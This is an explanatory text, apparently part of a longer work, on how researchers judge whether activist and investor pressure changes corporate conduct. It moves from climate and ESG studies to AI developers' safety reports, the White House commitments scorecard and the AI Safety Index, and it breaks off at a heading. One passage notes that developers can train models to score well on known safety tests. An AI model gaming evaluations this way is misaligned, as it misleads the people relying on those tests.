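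The economist Michael Spence argued that a signal separates good candidates from bad ones only if it costs the bad ones more. An expensive advertising campaign doesn't meet this condition, because any rich company can afford one whether or not it changes its conduct. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki apply Spence's idea to climate policy. In their sample, 181 of the 200 companies had endorsed a voluntary framework for climate reporting, and endorsing it costs almost nothing. If half of the companies had substantive climate policies, that half could have been at most about 1.2 times as likely as the other half to endorse the framework.

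The audit experiment in Gujarat allows a rough estimate of real likelihood ratios. Under the old system, 44 percent of readings were over the legal limit, and auditors passed about two-thirds of those. If they also passed every reading within the limit, they were only about 1.5 times as likely to pass a reading within the limit as one over it. The new system cut false passes by about 80 percent, which would raise the ratio to between 7 and 8 and make the same kind of report much better evidence.

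### When companies are rewarded for an indicator

Incentives can also make an indicator less informative. Suppose investors start to favour companies that have the costly indicator in the table. Companies that don't intend to change then have a reason to acquire it as cheaply as they can, perhaps by moving existing projects into the new budget. If the share of symbolic responders that have it rises from 10 to 50 percent, and the share of substantive responders from 60 to 75 percent, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.5. The costly indicator is then no better than the cheap one, and a researcher who still uses the old ratio will overstate the evidence by a factor of four. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

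Berg and colleagues warn that a chief executive whose pay depends on one ESG rating may "hit the target" but "miss the point". A single standard rating would end the disagreement between agencies, but it could make this problem worse. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose such a standard because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. They still think existing ratings contain some useful information, especially about the relationship between ESG performance and share returns.

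Gaming could also explain why the difference between index members and other companies disappeared when Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki switched to a different disclosure score. Large investors use ratings to choose shares, so index members may have worked especially hard on their CDP answers. But the two scores may instead measure different things, and the study cannot show which explanation is right.

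Rewarding companies for an indicator does less damage if they can meet it only by doing what their critics want. A company cannot complete a share buyback without buying the shares, so investors who reward completed buybacks will get more of them. A budget is easier to relabel, and a policy document is easier still. Researchers can limit the damage by checking a random sample of companies without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and using the results to recalculate the likelihood ratio. They could also keep some indicators secret, but companies would then find it harder to challenge mistakes in their scores.

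## Showing that pressure caused the change

Even when an independent record confirms a company's specific claim that it adopted the practice campaigners wanted, the company might have done so without them. To show that pressure caused the change, researchers need to know the counterfactual, or what the company would have done without pressure. They can't observe this, so they estimate it, usually from companies that faced less pressure or none.

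### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The simplest estimate of a campaign's effect is often wrong because activists do not choose their targets at random. It counts any change after the campaign as an effect, assuming that the company would otherwise have carried on as before. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large US companies and found that those that resisted shareholder activists drew the most boycotts and proposals. These companies were also the largest and had the most press coverage. Big, closely watched companies may improve faster or slower than others for reasons unrelated to any campaign. Activists may also pick a company because they think it is about to give way.

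More ordinary results tend to follow extreme ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The factory with the most accidents in a given year has probably had bad luck as well as bad management. If campaigners target it because of that year, its record will probably improve afterwards even if managers ignore them. A researcher can guard against mistaking this improvement for a response to pressure by comparing the later record with an average of several earlier years.

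A company may also have planned the change before the campaign began. If it closes a coal plant six months after a protest, it probably made the decision before the protest, since closures take a long time to arrange.

### Difference-in-differences

A better estimate uses the change at similar companies that campaigners left alone. The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (targeted after − targeted before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

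Suppose activists campaign over workplace safety at one group of companies. The invented figures below are yearly injuries per 1,000 workers.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted companies | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Comparison companies | 30 | 25 | −5 |

The estimated effect is −12 − (−5) = −7. The researcher assumes that the targeted companies would have had 35 injuries without the campaign, and attributes the difference between 35 and 28 to the campaign.

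This relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the campaign, the average at the targeted companies would have changed by the same amount as at the comparison companies. The two groups can start at different levels, as they do here. Researchers often check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable but not proven, because it concerns what would have happened without the campaign.

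Small departures from the assumption change the estimated effect. If both groups would have improved by the same percentage instead of the same amount, the targeted companies would have fallen to about 33 injuries without the campaign, and the estimate shrinks from 7 to about 5. Regression to the mean can also shrink it. If both groups would have improved by the same amount, but the targeted companies normally have 36 injuries and had 40 in an unusually bad year, they would have fallen to 31 without the campaign, and the estimate is only 3.

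The comparison companies must also be unaffected by the campaign. If they improve safety because they fear being targeted next, part of the campaign's effect will appear in their figures and the estimate will be too small.

### Shareholder proposals and later conduct

Researchers often study shareholder proposals because they leave a dated public record. During the years McDonnell and colleagues studied, anyone who had held $2,000 of a US company's shares for a year could put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. Managers can agree to the request so that the shareholder withdraws the proposal, let the vote go ahead, or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission for permission to exclude the proposal. Proposals rarely pass, and the votes almost never bind the company, so proposals work mainly by drawing attention.

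David, Bloom and Hillman (2007), in *Investor Activism, Managerial Responsiveness, and Corporate Social Performance*, related shareholder proposals to companies' later social performance. Managers were more likely to settle with shareholders who had power, legitimacy and an urgent claim. But proposals were associated with worse social performance, and settling with those shareholders did not appear to improve it. David and colleagues suggest that the settlements were symbolic and that managers diverted resources into resisting the activists.

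Their explanation is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if shareholders targeted companies whose conduct was already getting worse. Adjusting for past performance only partly solves this problem, because shareholders may notice signs of decline before they appear in a rating.

Bams, van der Kroft and Maas (2026), in *Heterogeneous stakeholder pressure*, tried to deal with targeting by using an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a company's later conduct only by changing the pressure on it. They used waves of shareholder proposals, reasoning that a company pressured during a wave is less likely to have been singled out for its own conduct. The method fails if whatever started the wave, such as a scandal, also changed companies' conduct directly.

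The study uses 785 yearly observations of US companies to compare scattered demands with focused ones. When demands covered a wider mix of issues or came from a wider mix of shareholders, fewer companies later adopted a substantive approach. An increase of one standard deviation in either kind of variety lowered the share that did by 7 to 8 percentage points. These results suggest that activists do better when they agree on what they want, but the study does not compare companies under pressure with companies under none.

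Bams and colleagues classify companies largely by results. They treat injury rates as substantive but safety training as symbolic, so a company that trained everyone and had as many accidents as before would score well only on the symbolic side. Federal records provide some outside support for their scores. Companies with higher substantive scores released less toxic pollution, while those with higher symbolic scores released more.

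### Early and late joiners of a climate programme

Pressure can also lead companies to join the same programme for different reasons. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) studied Climate Challenge, which US electric utilities and the Department of Energy ran from 1995 to 2000. The industry hoped the programme would make greenhouse gas regulation unnecessary. Each utility set its own commitment, faced no penalty for missing it and could leave at any time.

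Of the 132 utilities in the study, 62 joined at a public ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. The researchers first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, using factors such as how its state's members of Congress voted on the environment and how much it spent on regulatory cases. They then tested whether those probabilities predicted each utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. They used these two steps to try to separate the effect of joining from the characteristics that led utilities to join.

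Early joiners had faced more political pressure and were more visible. A utility among the four largest sellers in its state had nearly three times the odds of joining early rather than staying out. Late joiners had invested less in pollution controls than even the utilities that never joined.

Participants as a whole did not have significantly lower emissions than non-participants, but early joiners did. Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that early joiners tended to cooperate substantively and late joiners symbolically. A study that treated all 83 participants as one group would have missed this difference. But with only 21 late joiners, the lack of a significant difference between them and non-participants is weak evidence that they did nothing.

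The size of the early joiners' reduction is unclear. The article reports 14.1 percent, but in its worked example a utility's emissions fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, or about 70 percent.

The causal claim is also uncertain. The outcome was the level of emissions in each year, not the change since the programme began, so utilities that were already cleaner could appear to have improved. The method also assumes that political pressure affected emissions only by leading utilities to join Climate Challenge. But states whose politicians favour environmental laws may also regulate power plants more strictly, which would reduce emissions with or without the programme.

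### Committees, reports and later concessions

Companies under pressure may also make changes that nobody asked for. Using data from 1993 to 2009, McDonnell and colleagues tested whether activism led 300 companies to publish a first social responsibility report or create a board committee on the subject, and whether those that did so then became more receptive to activists.

Each additional boycott or shareholder proposal in the previous year was associated with about 16 percent higher odds of publishing a first report and 26 percent higher odds of creating a committee. The result for reports just misses the usual threshold for significance if the test allows for an effect in either direction.

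These changes were mostly not direct concessions. No proposal asked for a committee. Shareholders filed 194 proposals that asked for a report, but the company published its first one the following year in only three cases. Many of the other proposals went to companies that already had a report.

For the second step, the researchers scored how companies treated social proposals, from −1 if a company tried to exclude all of them to 1 if it agreed to all of them. They paired each of 121 adoptions of a report or committee with a company that was about as likely to adopt one that year but did not. They compared scores from the year before the adoption with those from the year after.

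The difference-in-differences estimate was 0.23 points in favour of the adopters, and a difference of about 0.21 remained four years after adoption. But the comparison companies' scores fell by about 0.15, so the adopters' scores rose by only about 0.08. Most of the estimated effect therefore depends on the assumption that the adopters would also have become less receptive had they not adopted. The main analysis includes only one year before adoption, which is not enough to show whether the paired companies' scores had been moving together.

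This comparison also tests only half of the argument, that committees and reports made companies more receptive. The evidence for the other half, that activism led to committees and reports, comes from the earlier regressions, where targeting is harder to rule out.

McDonnell and colleagues repeated the comparison with ratings of social responsibility and found no significant difference. They use this to argue that the adopters were not becoming more responsible in general. The same result means the study found no sign of better conduct beyond the treatment of activists. A committee that began as a symbol may have given later campaigners more influence, but the study does not show what the campaigners achieved with that influence.

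### Designs for a handful of companies

These methods need dozens or hundreds of companies, but only a few developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If campaigners target one of six developers, that company has a one-in-six chance of improving the most even if the campaign has no effect. The developers also face many of the same journalists, investors and new disclosure laws, and they watch each other closely, so none of them can serve as an unaffected comparison. Researchers can still use four designs, which work best together.

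One method is to follow a single company over time and look for a sudden change at a known date. This works best with many observations on both sides of the date, since one late report followed by one prompt report could easily be chance. It also requires that nothing else important happened at about the same time. If a campaign and a new law arrive in the same month, the timing can't show which one caused the change.

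A second design compares practices within one company. Suppose campaigners ask a developer to name its outside testers but not to disclose its energy use. If the developer starts naming testers and continues to withhold its energy figures, a general move towards openness is a less likely explanation. This is difference-in-differences with practices in place of companies. The comparison will exaggerate the campaign's effect if the company takes staff away from the other practice to meet the demand.

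A third design, staggered targeting, is possible when campaigns reach companies at different times. If one company changes soon after a campaign in March and another soon after a campaign in September, a single industry-wide event is unlikely to explain both changes. Until September, the second company can serve as a comparison for the first. But the second company may change early because it expects to be next, and campaigners may choose the order based on which company seems most likely to concede.

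Researchers can also trace the decision through documents such as minutes, drafts, budgets and emails. A plan dated before the campaign is strong evidence that the company would have acted anyway, although pressure may still have made it act sooner. A memo that recommends the change because of the campaign is strong evidence that the company would not have acted otherwise. Companies rarely publish such records, but lawsuits and official inquiries sometimes reveal them. Public statements are easier to find and can at least show what a company had promised by a certain date.

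### Google's late safety report

The 2025 campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates how much these designs can show using public evidence. Google opened the model to the public on 25 March without a safety report. According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow when the production version launched. After the first card appeared on 16 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that Google had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

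In their letter of 29 August, the parliamentarians rejected the "experimental" defence because anyone on the internet could already use the model. They also cited the Seoul commitment to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in testing. The published letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now lists 63 signatories, three more than the press reported at the time. In its reply, which Nolan quotes, Google neither defined deployment nor gave a timetable for reports.

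The table shows how long users waited for safety documents on selected models before and after the letter.

| Model | Release | Safety document | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the letter** | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Dangerous-capability results, June 2024 | About 120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | First model card, 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Details of specific evaluations, 28 April 2025 | 34 |
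| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Model card, 1 August 2025 | 0 |
| **After the letter** | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Model card, 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | Model card, 17 December 2025 | 0 |
| Upgrade to Deep Think | Early 2026 | No safety results at release | Not known |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to a restricted group | Model card, by 13 October 2026 | 13 at most |

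The card dates from August 2025 onwards come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which gives only the date when Google published or last updated each card. It dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card to 27 June 2025, although the first version appeared in April. A card may therefore have first appeared before its listed date, so the real gap may be shorter. The 2024 figure is for a different kind of document and comes from Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project. *Google AI Model Report* cites him as saying that these were the last such results Google had published by the spring of 2025.

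Google had already published the card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on the day of its release, four weeks before the letter. The letter therefore cannot have started this practice, though it may have helped to sustain it. Earlier pressure might have started it, since the press had criticised Google in April and PauseAI had protested at the end of June. But Deep Think was a smaller release, for paying subscribers, and one card published on time does not establish a trend.

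Google may also have been returning to normal after an unusual lapse. Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, pointed out in the spring of 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta had published system cards, which are similar documents, when Google had not. If prompt publication was the industry's norm, Google had reasons to catch up even without a campaign. The slow publication of the 2024 results counts against this explanation because it suggests that the problem affected more than one model.

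OpenAI offers a rough comparison. TIME reports that it published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing the tool in February 2025, but had same-day reports for GPT-5 and other recent launches. Both companies thus went from 22 days to 0, and the difference-in-differences estimate for the campaign is zero:

(0 − 22) − (0 − 22) = 0

The same pressure may still have moved both companies, because journalists were criticising OpenAI too. OpenAI's record was also less consistent than the two figures suggest, since it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. But the comparison makes it hard to attribute the change to PauseAI's choice of Google as a target. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London. For a researcher, that is a better reason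 than a belief that Google was about to give way.

The result also depends on what counts as a release. If the delay were measured from the finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the experimental one, the first card would have been early. The definition of deployment that the signatories demanded therefore affects whether there was any delay to reduce. The same problem makes the last row of the table hard to interpret, because most of the public could not use Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

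Google's response to the demand to name outside testers is better evidence that pressure had an effect. According to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google did not answer when Fortune asked in April whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. The updated card later that month mentioned outside testers without naming them. When TIME covered the letter in August, a spokesperson confirmed that the institute had received the model and named three other testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

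Google had presumably known these names for months, so a general improvement in its reporting does not easily explain when it released them. Pressure from the letter, or from a journalist asking about it, is the most likely reason. However, this was a small concession, not yet a change in how Google reports on its models. It covered one model, reached the public through a magazine, and did not include the full testing dates that the signatories wanted.

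Public documents explain the longer report of June 2025 better than they explain the same-day cards. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, Google had already promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, along with regular reports on dangerous capabilities. Google had therefore planned the June report before the protest and the letter, though perhaps not before the first criticism in the press. It did not promise in the card to publish future cards on release day. An internal message from before August 2025 that proposed same-day publication and gave a reason for it would be better evidence of the cause than many more same-day cards.

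## Scorecards of AI developers' safety promises

The dates of Google's safety reports show how one company handled one promise. A scorecard rates several companies against a fixed list of indicators, so readers can compare them without working through hundreds of policy documents. The results depend heavily on how the scorers turn each promise into something they can mark, and on what they do when they find no evidence.

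### From a pledge to a yes-or-no question

In July 2023, the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to publish reports on what the models can do, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no way to monitor them.

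In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they drew from the original wording of the eight commitments. For example, in one sentence of the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Each of these four promises became an indicator.

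Two authors independently judged every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements each. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A score of 1 means they found a company document good enough to show that the company had kept that part of the promise. A score of 0 means they did not. The company may have done nothing, acted without publishing anything, or published a document that the scorers missed.

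The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6 percent, which the authors call substantial agreement. They do not report Cohen's kappa. If each scorer awarded a point about 53 percent of the time, the rate in the final results, they would have agreed on about half of the judgements by chance, and kappa would be about 0.51. On the scale where 0.63 counts as "substantial", 0.51 is only "moderate". All the authors discussed the 117 disagreements before settling the final scores.

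### Scores from 13 to 83 percent

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The average was 53.3 percent in the published article's results section and 54 percent in its abstract.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average score is 17 percent in the abstract, which also reports that 11 of the 16 companies scored 0, but 22.9 percent in the results section. The difference is three points out of 48 and probably comes from how Palantir, a data analysis company, was scored. In a longer version of the article that explains each score, Wang and colleagues gave Palantir all three points by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. But they also list it among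 the companies that scored 0.

Default points had a larger effect on the commitment to watermark AI-generated audio and images, where companies averaged 92.2 percent. Many companies got full marks because their main models produce neither. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came this way, as did four of the 11 points earned by Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi. Without those four indicators, Anthropic's score would fall from 80 to 77 percent and Inflection's from 37 to 27 percent.

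The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other companies. Part of this difference comes from the scoring method, because forum membership alone could earn a company two points for sharing information. Two points are worth nearly 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

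Every company earned a point for joining a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute and another for reporting its models' capabilities, which is also good advertising. Both indicators therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot be used to distinguish between the companies.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed two months later averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies signed first, much as cleaner utilities may have been quicker to join Climate Challenge. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed any company's behavior.

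### What one point proves

A trust and safety team deals with abuse of a company's products. To score 1 for "empowering" such a team, a company had to identify it explicitly and publish some indication that the team had adequate resources, authority to address risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection did so. Google said it had made trust and safety assessments part of its process for launching models, and Inflection said it had authorised its safety team to block malicious users.

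Neither point shows what the team did in practice. According to The Star's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety* (2024), Google was cutting fewer than 10 jobs from a trust and safety team of about 250 in March 2024, while asking its members to be on standby over a weekend to fix problems with Gemini. The study's rules excluded press reports, so this information could not affect the score. The cut was less than 4 percent and does not prove that the team lost authority, but a reader who sees only the score of 1 cannot tell whether the team was growing or shrinking.

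Inflection received its point for a policy it published in 2023. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, nine months before the study's cut-off date, but the policy was still available to score.

A score of 0 is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI got 0 because the scorers found a Safety and Security Committee but no mention of a trust and safety team. Anthropic got 0 although it had described safety work as a central goal. Either company might have had people doing this job under another name. The indicator would be more useful if it required a dated example of a launch that the team had delayed or altered, because a company with a team in name only would find such an example much harder to supply.

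Other points depend on how generously the scorers read a document. The companies had promised to include AI systems in their bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI this point, saying it had expanded its bounty to cover problems with its models. They cited the company's 2023 announcement of the bounty. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first pledges, reported that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models. OpenAI may have changed the rules later in 2024, but the 2023 announcement could not show that.

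### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from company documents, press reports, outside safety tests and a questionnaire. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the questionnaire.

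Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded only the domains closest to their own field and gave each company one grade per domain, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the experts agreed.

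The table shows the overall grades and the grades for two of the domains. "Current harms" mainly covers how models perform on external safety tests, but also includes privacy, serious incidents and military use. "Information sharing" covers what companies disclose, which voluntary codes they have joined and how they deal with regulators. The scores in brackets use a scale where an A is worth 4.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Information sharing |
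|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | C− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D− |

The institute's text also gives OpenAI a C+, but 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

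All nine companies did at least as well on information sharing as they did overall. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall but below both on current harms, so a reader who cares more about outcomes than policies and disclosure might rank Meta last of the three.

A company could also meet some of the indicators without changing its operations. These include whether it answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company that refuses to sign may be careless about safety, or it may disagree with the institute about policy.

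One of the institute's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". The reviewers thought that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. For example, they contrasted what Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says in public with how Google acts politically.

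The reviewers judged that there was a gap between claims and conduct, but they did not score the two separately. A chief executive's general remarks also imply less about a company's practices than a formal pledge does. The evidence is stronger where a company has changed a specific promise. For example, the reviewers concluded that four leading developers had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development.

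The grades are also only a rough guide to change over time. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, and xAI fell from a D to an F. Between the two editions, the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. With no fixed weights, a company's grade could fall by one step even if its conduct stayed the same.

### Missing evidence and press reports

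The two scorecards treat missing evidence differently. If a company guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about how, Wang and colleagues would give it 0 out of 3. The Future of Life Institute left investment in protecting weights out of its index because companies rarely disclose it. The first method therefore penalizes companies that keep their security secret for good reasons, but under the second, even terrible security loses a company no points.

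The institute's reviewers still gave low grades to companies that published little about other subjects. This is a particular problem when comparing companies with Chinese developers, which operate under government rules and standards and make fewer voluntary pledges. The institute gave the reviewers a summary of those rules so that they would not assume a company lacked a practice just because it had not pledged to follow it.

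Press reports can reveal conduct that a company would never disclose, so a scorer who reads only its policies can give it too much credit. The institute's reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but lowered its grade because the company had enforced an agreement that barred a person from criticising it.

Journalists watch some companies less closely than others, and where there is little coverage, an absence of reported scandals is weak evidence of good conduct. When the reviewers graded DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral on accountability, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

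Expert graders can consider such context, which a yes-or-no indicator leaves out. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. But their method lets readers look up the reason for each point and dispute it, as with OpenAI's bug bounty. Nobody outside the institute can trace a C+ back to particular decisions in the same way.

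### Ratings of frameworks and transparency

Other scorecards are narrower. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates AI developers' published safety frameworks. These policies set out which risks a developer tests for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. The indicators behind the ratings, which SaferAI updated in July 2026, cover how companies identify risks, whether they set measurable danger thresholds, how they reduce the risks and who is responsible for them.

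A high rating from SaferAI means that a company has a good framework on paper, but not necessarily that the company follows it. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks, although its own reviewers decided the grades. High ratings from both organisations are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators to measure how much developers disclose about the data and computing power used to build a model, its capabilities and risks, and how people use it. Wang and colleagues based their scoring method on the index. Because the index is meant to measure only transparency, a high score on it needs less interpretation than a high score for keeping safety promises.

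Scorecards also go out of date. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman built two websites, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, that assess developers' safety work in technical detail. As of summer 2026, neither had been updated since September 2025. The institute still used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research but had to add newer papers itself.

### Trackers that record edits to policies

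A scorecard usually assesses a company's current policies, so it can miss a promise the company has removed. Policy trackers solve this by saving copies of a company's web pages at regular intervals and comparing each copy with the previous one. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, has run a tracker called Watchtower. Wang and colleagues found that companies often retire documents or bury them deep in their websites, so these archives also help people who make scorecards.

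The comparison shows what changed and roughly when, but someone still has to decide whether the change matters. Suppose a developer writes in its policy in March that it "will" commission an outside safety review before every major release, and by June has changed "will" to "may". The tracker would record a one-word change, but that word turns a promise into an option. A redesign of the same page might change hundreds of words without altering any promise.

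Companies may describe their own edits in neutral terms. Anthropic says on its transparency page that it updated its safety framework in February 2026 to reflect its current understanding of AI. The institute's reviewers described version 3.0 of the same framework as a retreat from earlier commitments. Readers can compare the old and new texts to judge for themselves.

A company can edit a safety promise without changing its conduct. If it never carried out the reviews it promised, weakening the promise only brings its policy into line with its practice. A scorecard therefore needs the original promise as well as the current one, as with BP's spending plans.

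### What companies can say in reply

Companies and scorers often disagree about what a promise meant. Meta said it had kept its commitment to share information by publishing details of its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting, and gave points for information sharing only if a company shared something beyond what it made public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but received no point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

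In reply to criticism, Meta also told Transformer that it did not test specifically for self-replication, meaning whether its models could copy themselves, but did test whether they could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be an earlier step towards it. This is a reasonable argument about risk, but the White House text names self-replication. A scorer who accepted the substitute would be judging whether Meta's testing was sensible rather than whether Meta had kept its promise.

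A stronger objection is that most of the commitments never required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and that some companies may have kept promises without leaving public evidence. They reply that the companies made the commitments publicly and claim to support transparency, and that using only company documents is fair because each company controls what it publishes. That control means companies can improve their scores, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

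Secrecy about security is easier to defend, since details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues respond that each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more. But no developer met all three. Anthropic had disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft had disclosed limits on who could access the model weights. Companies can therefore reveal some of their security measures, but it is unclear whether a company could safely reveal all of them.

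The commitments also suited some companies better than others, because the White House gave almost the same text to developers of frontier models and to businesses that mainly build on other companies' models. Wang and colleagues agree, and recommend that governments write separate commitments for different kinds of company, define what counts as keeping them, and require regular public reports.

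### Disclosure and conduct

Some promises are to disclose information. Seven of the 30 White House indicators measure whether a company publishes information about its models, such as their limitations and the results of safety tests. A published report is direct evidence that the company did what it promised, though it doesn't show that the report is complete or true. Outsiders can also check some other promises, for example by reading the rules of a bug bounty or testing a watermark detector.

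About ten of the indicators concern activities that take place mostly inside companies or between them, including red-teaming, the protection of model weights and the authority of a trust and safety team. For these, a company's own description is an unverified, voluntary self-report. The Future of Life Institute has the same problem with much of its evidence. It states that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also states that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

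Its best evidence of how companies behave comes from press investigations and safety tests that outsiders run on the models. The tests are harder for a company to influence than a questionnaire, but developers can train their models to do well on a test they know about. The institute treats the results as a minimum standard because the tests miss harms such as self-harm by users.

Scorecards may still change what companies do. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of an older index of technology companies' respect for users' rights. The analysis drew on internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. But if campaigners reward higher scores, the easiest way for a company to earn one may be to publish more.

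Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for listing its commitments on one page next to the actions it has taken. Such a page makes it easier to find evidence that earns points, so it could raise a company's score without any change in its operations. It also gives critics more claims to check. For example, Anthropic states there that it publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, which anyone can check against the reports' dates. Testing its statement that employees can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation would require confidential interviews.

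Scorers could measure this problem with back-checks like those in Gujarat. They could draw 50 of the points at random and ask the companies to show an independent auditor, in confidence, dated records of the practices behind them. If the auditor confirmed 45, published documents would be a fairly good guide to conduct. If the auditor confirmed only 20, the scores would mostly reflect how well companies write about safety.

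## Safety staff and published safety research

Employing people costs more than publishing a policy, so a large safety team should be harder to fake than a published promise. Safety headcount is the number of people a company employs to make its AI systems safe, usually given as a share of its staff. AI developers have no common definition of it, and the figure depends on who counts as safety staff and what their number is compared with.

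### Who counts, and out of how many

The narrowest definition of safety staff covers alignment researchers, who study how to make models do what their developers intend, and interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally. A broader definition adds the people who test models for dangerous abilities and the engineers who build filters against misuse. The broadest also includes content moderators, who deal with abusive material, and security engineers, who keep intruders out of the company's systems.

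The table applies these definitions to an invented company with 4,000 employees, of whom 1,200 are technical staff.

| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of all staff | Share of technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability researchers | 60 | 1.5 percent | 5 percent |
| Also testers and filter engineers | 180 | 4.5 percent | 15 percent |
| Also moderators and security engineers | 400 | 10 percent | Not comparable, since moderators are not technical staff |

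The company could truthfully report a safety staff share of 1.5 percent or 15 percent. It could also raise that share from 4.5 to 10 percent without hiring anyone, by adopting the broadest definition. If it kept the middle definition and dismissed 1,000 sales staff, the share would rise to 6 percent.

The right definition of safety staff depends on what the company's critics want. If they want more research on controlling future models, the 60 researchers are the relevant group, and 220 moderators and security engineers are no substitute. If they are worried about chatbots encouraging self-harm, the filter engineers and moderators matter more.

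### A columnist's estimate

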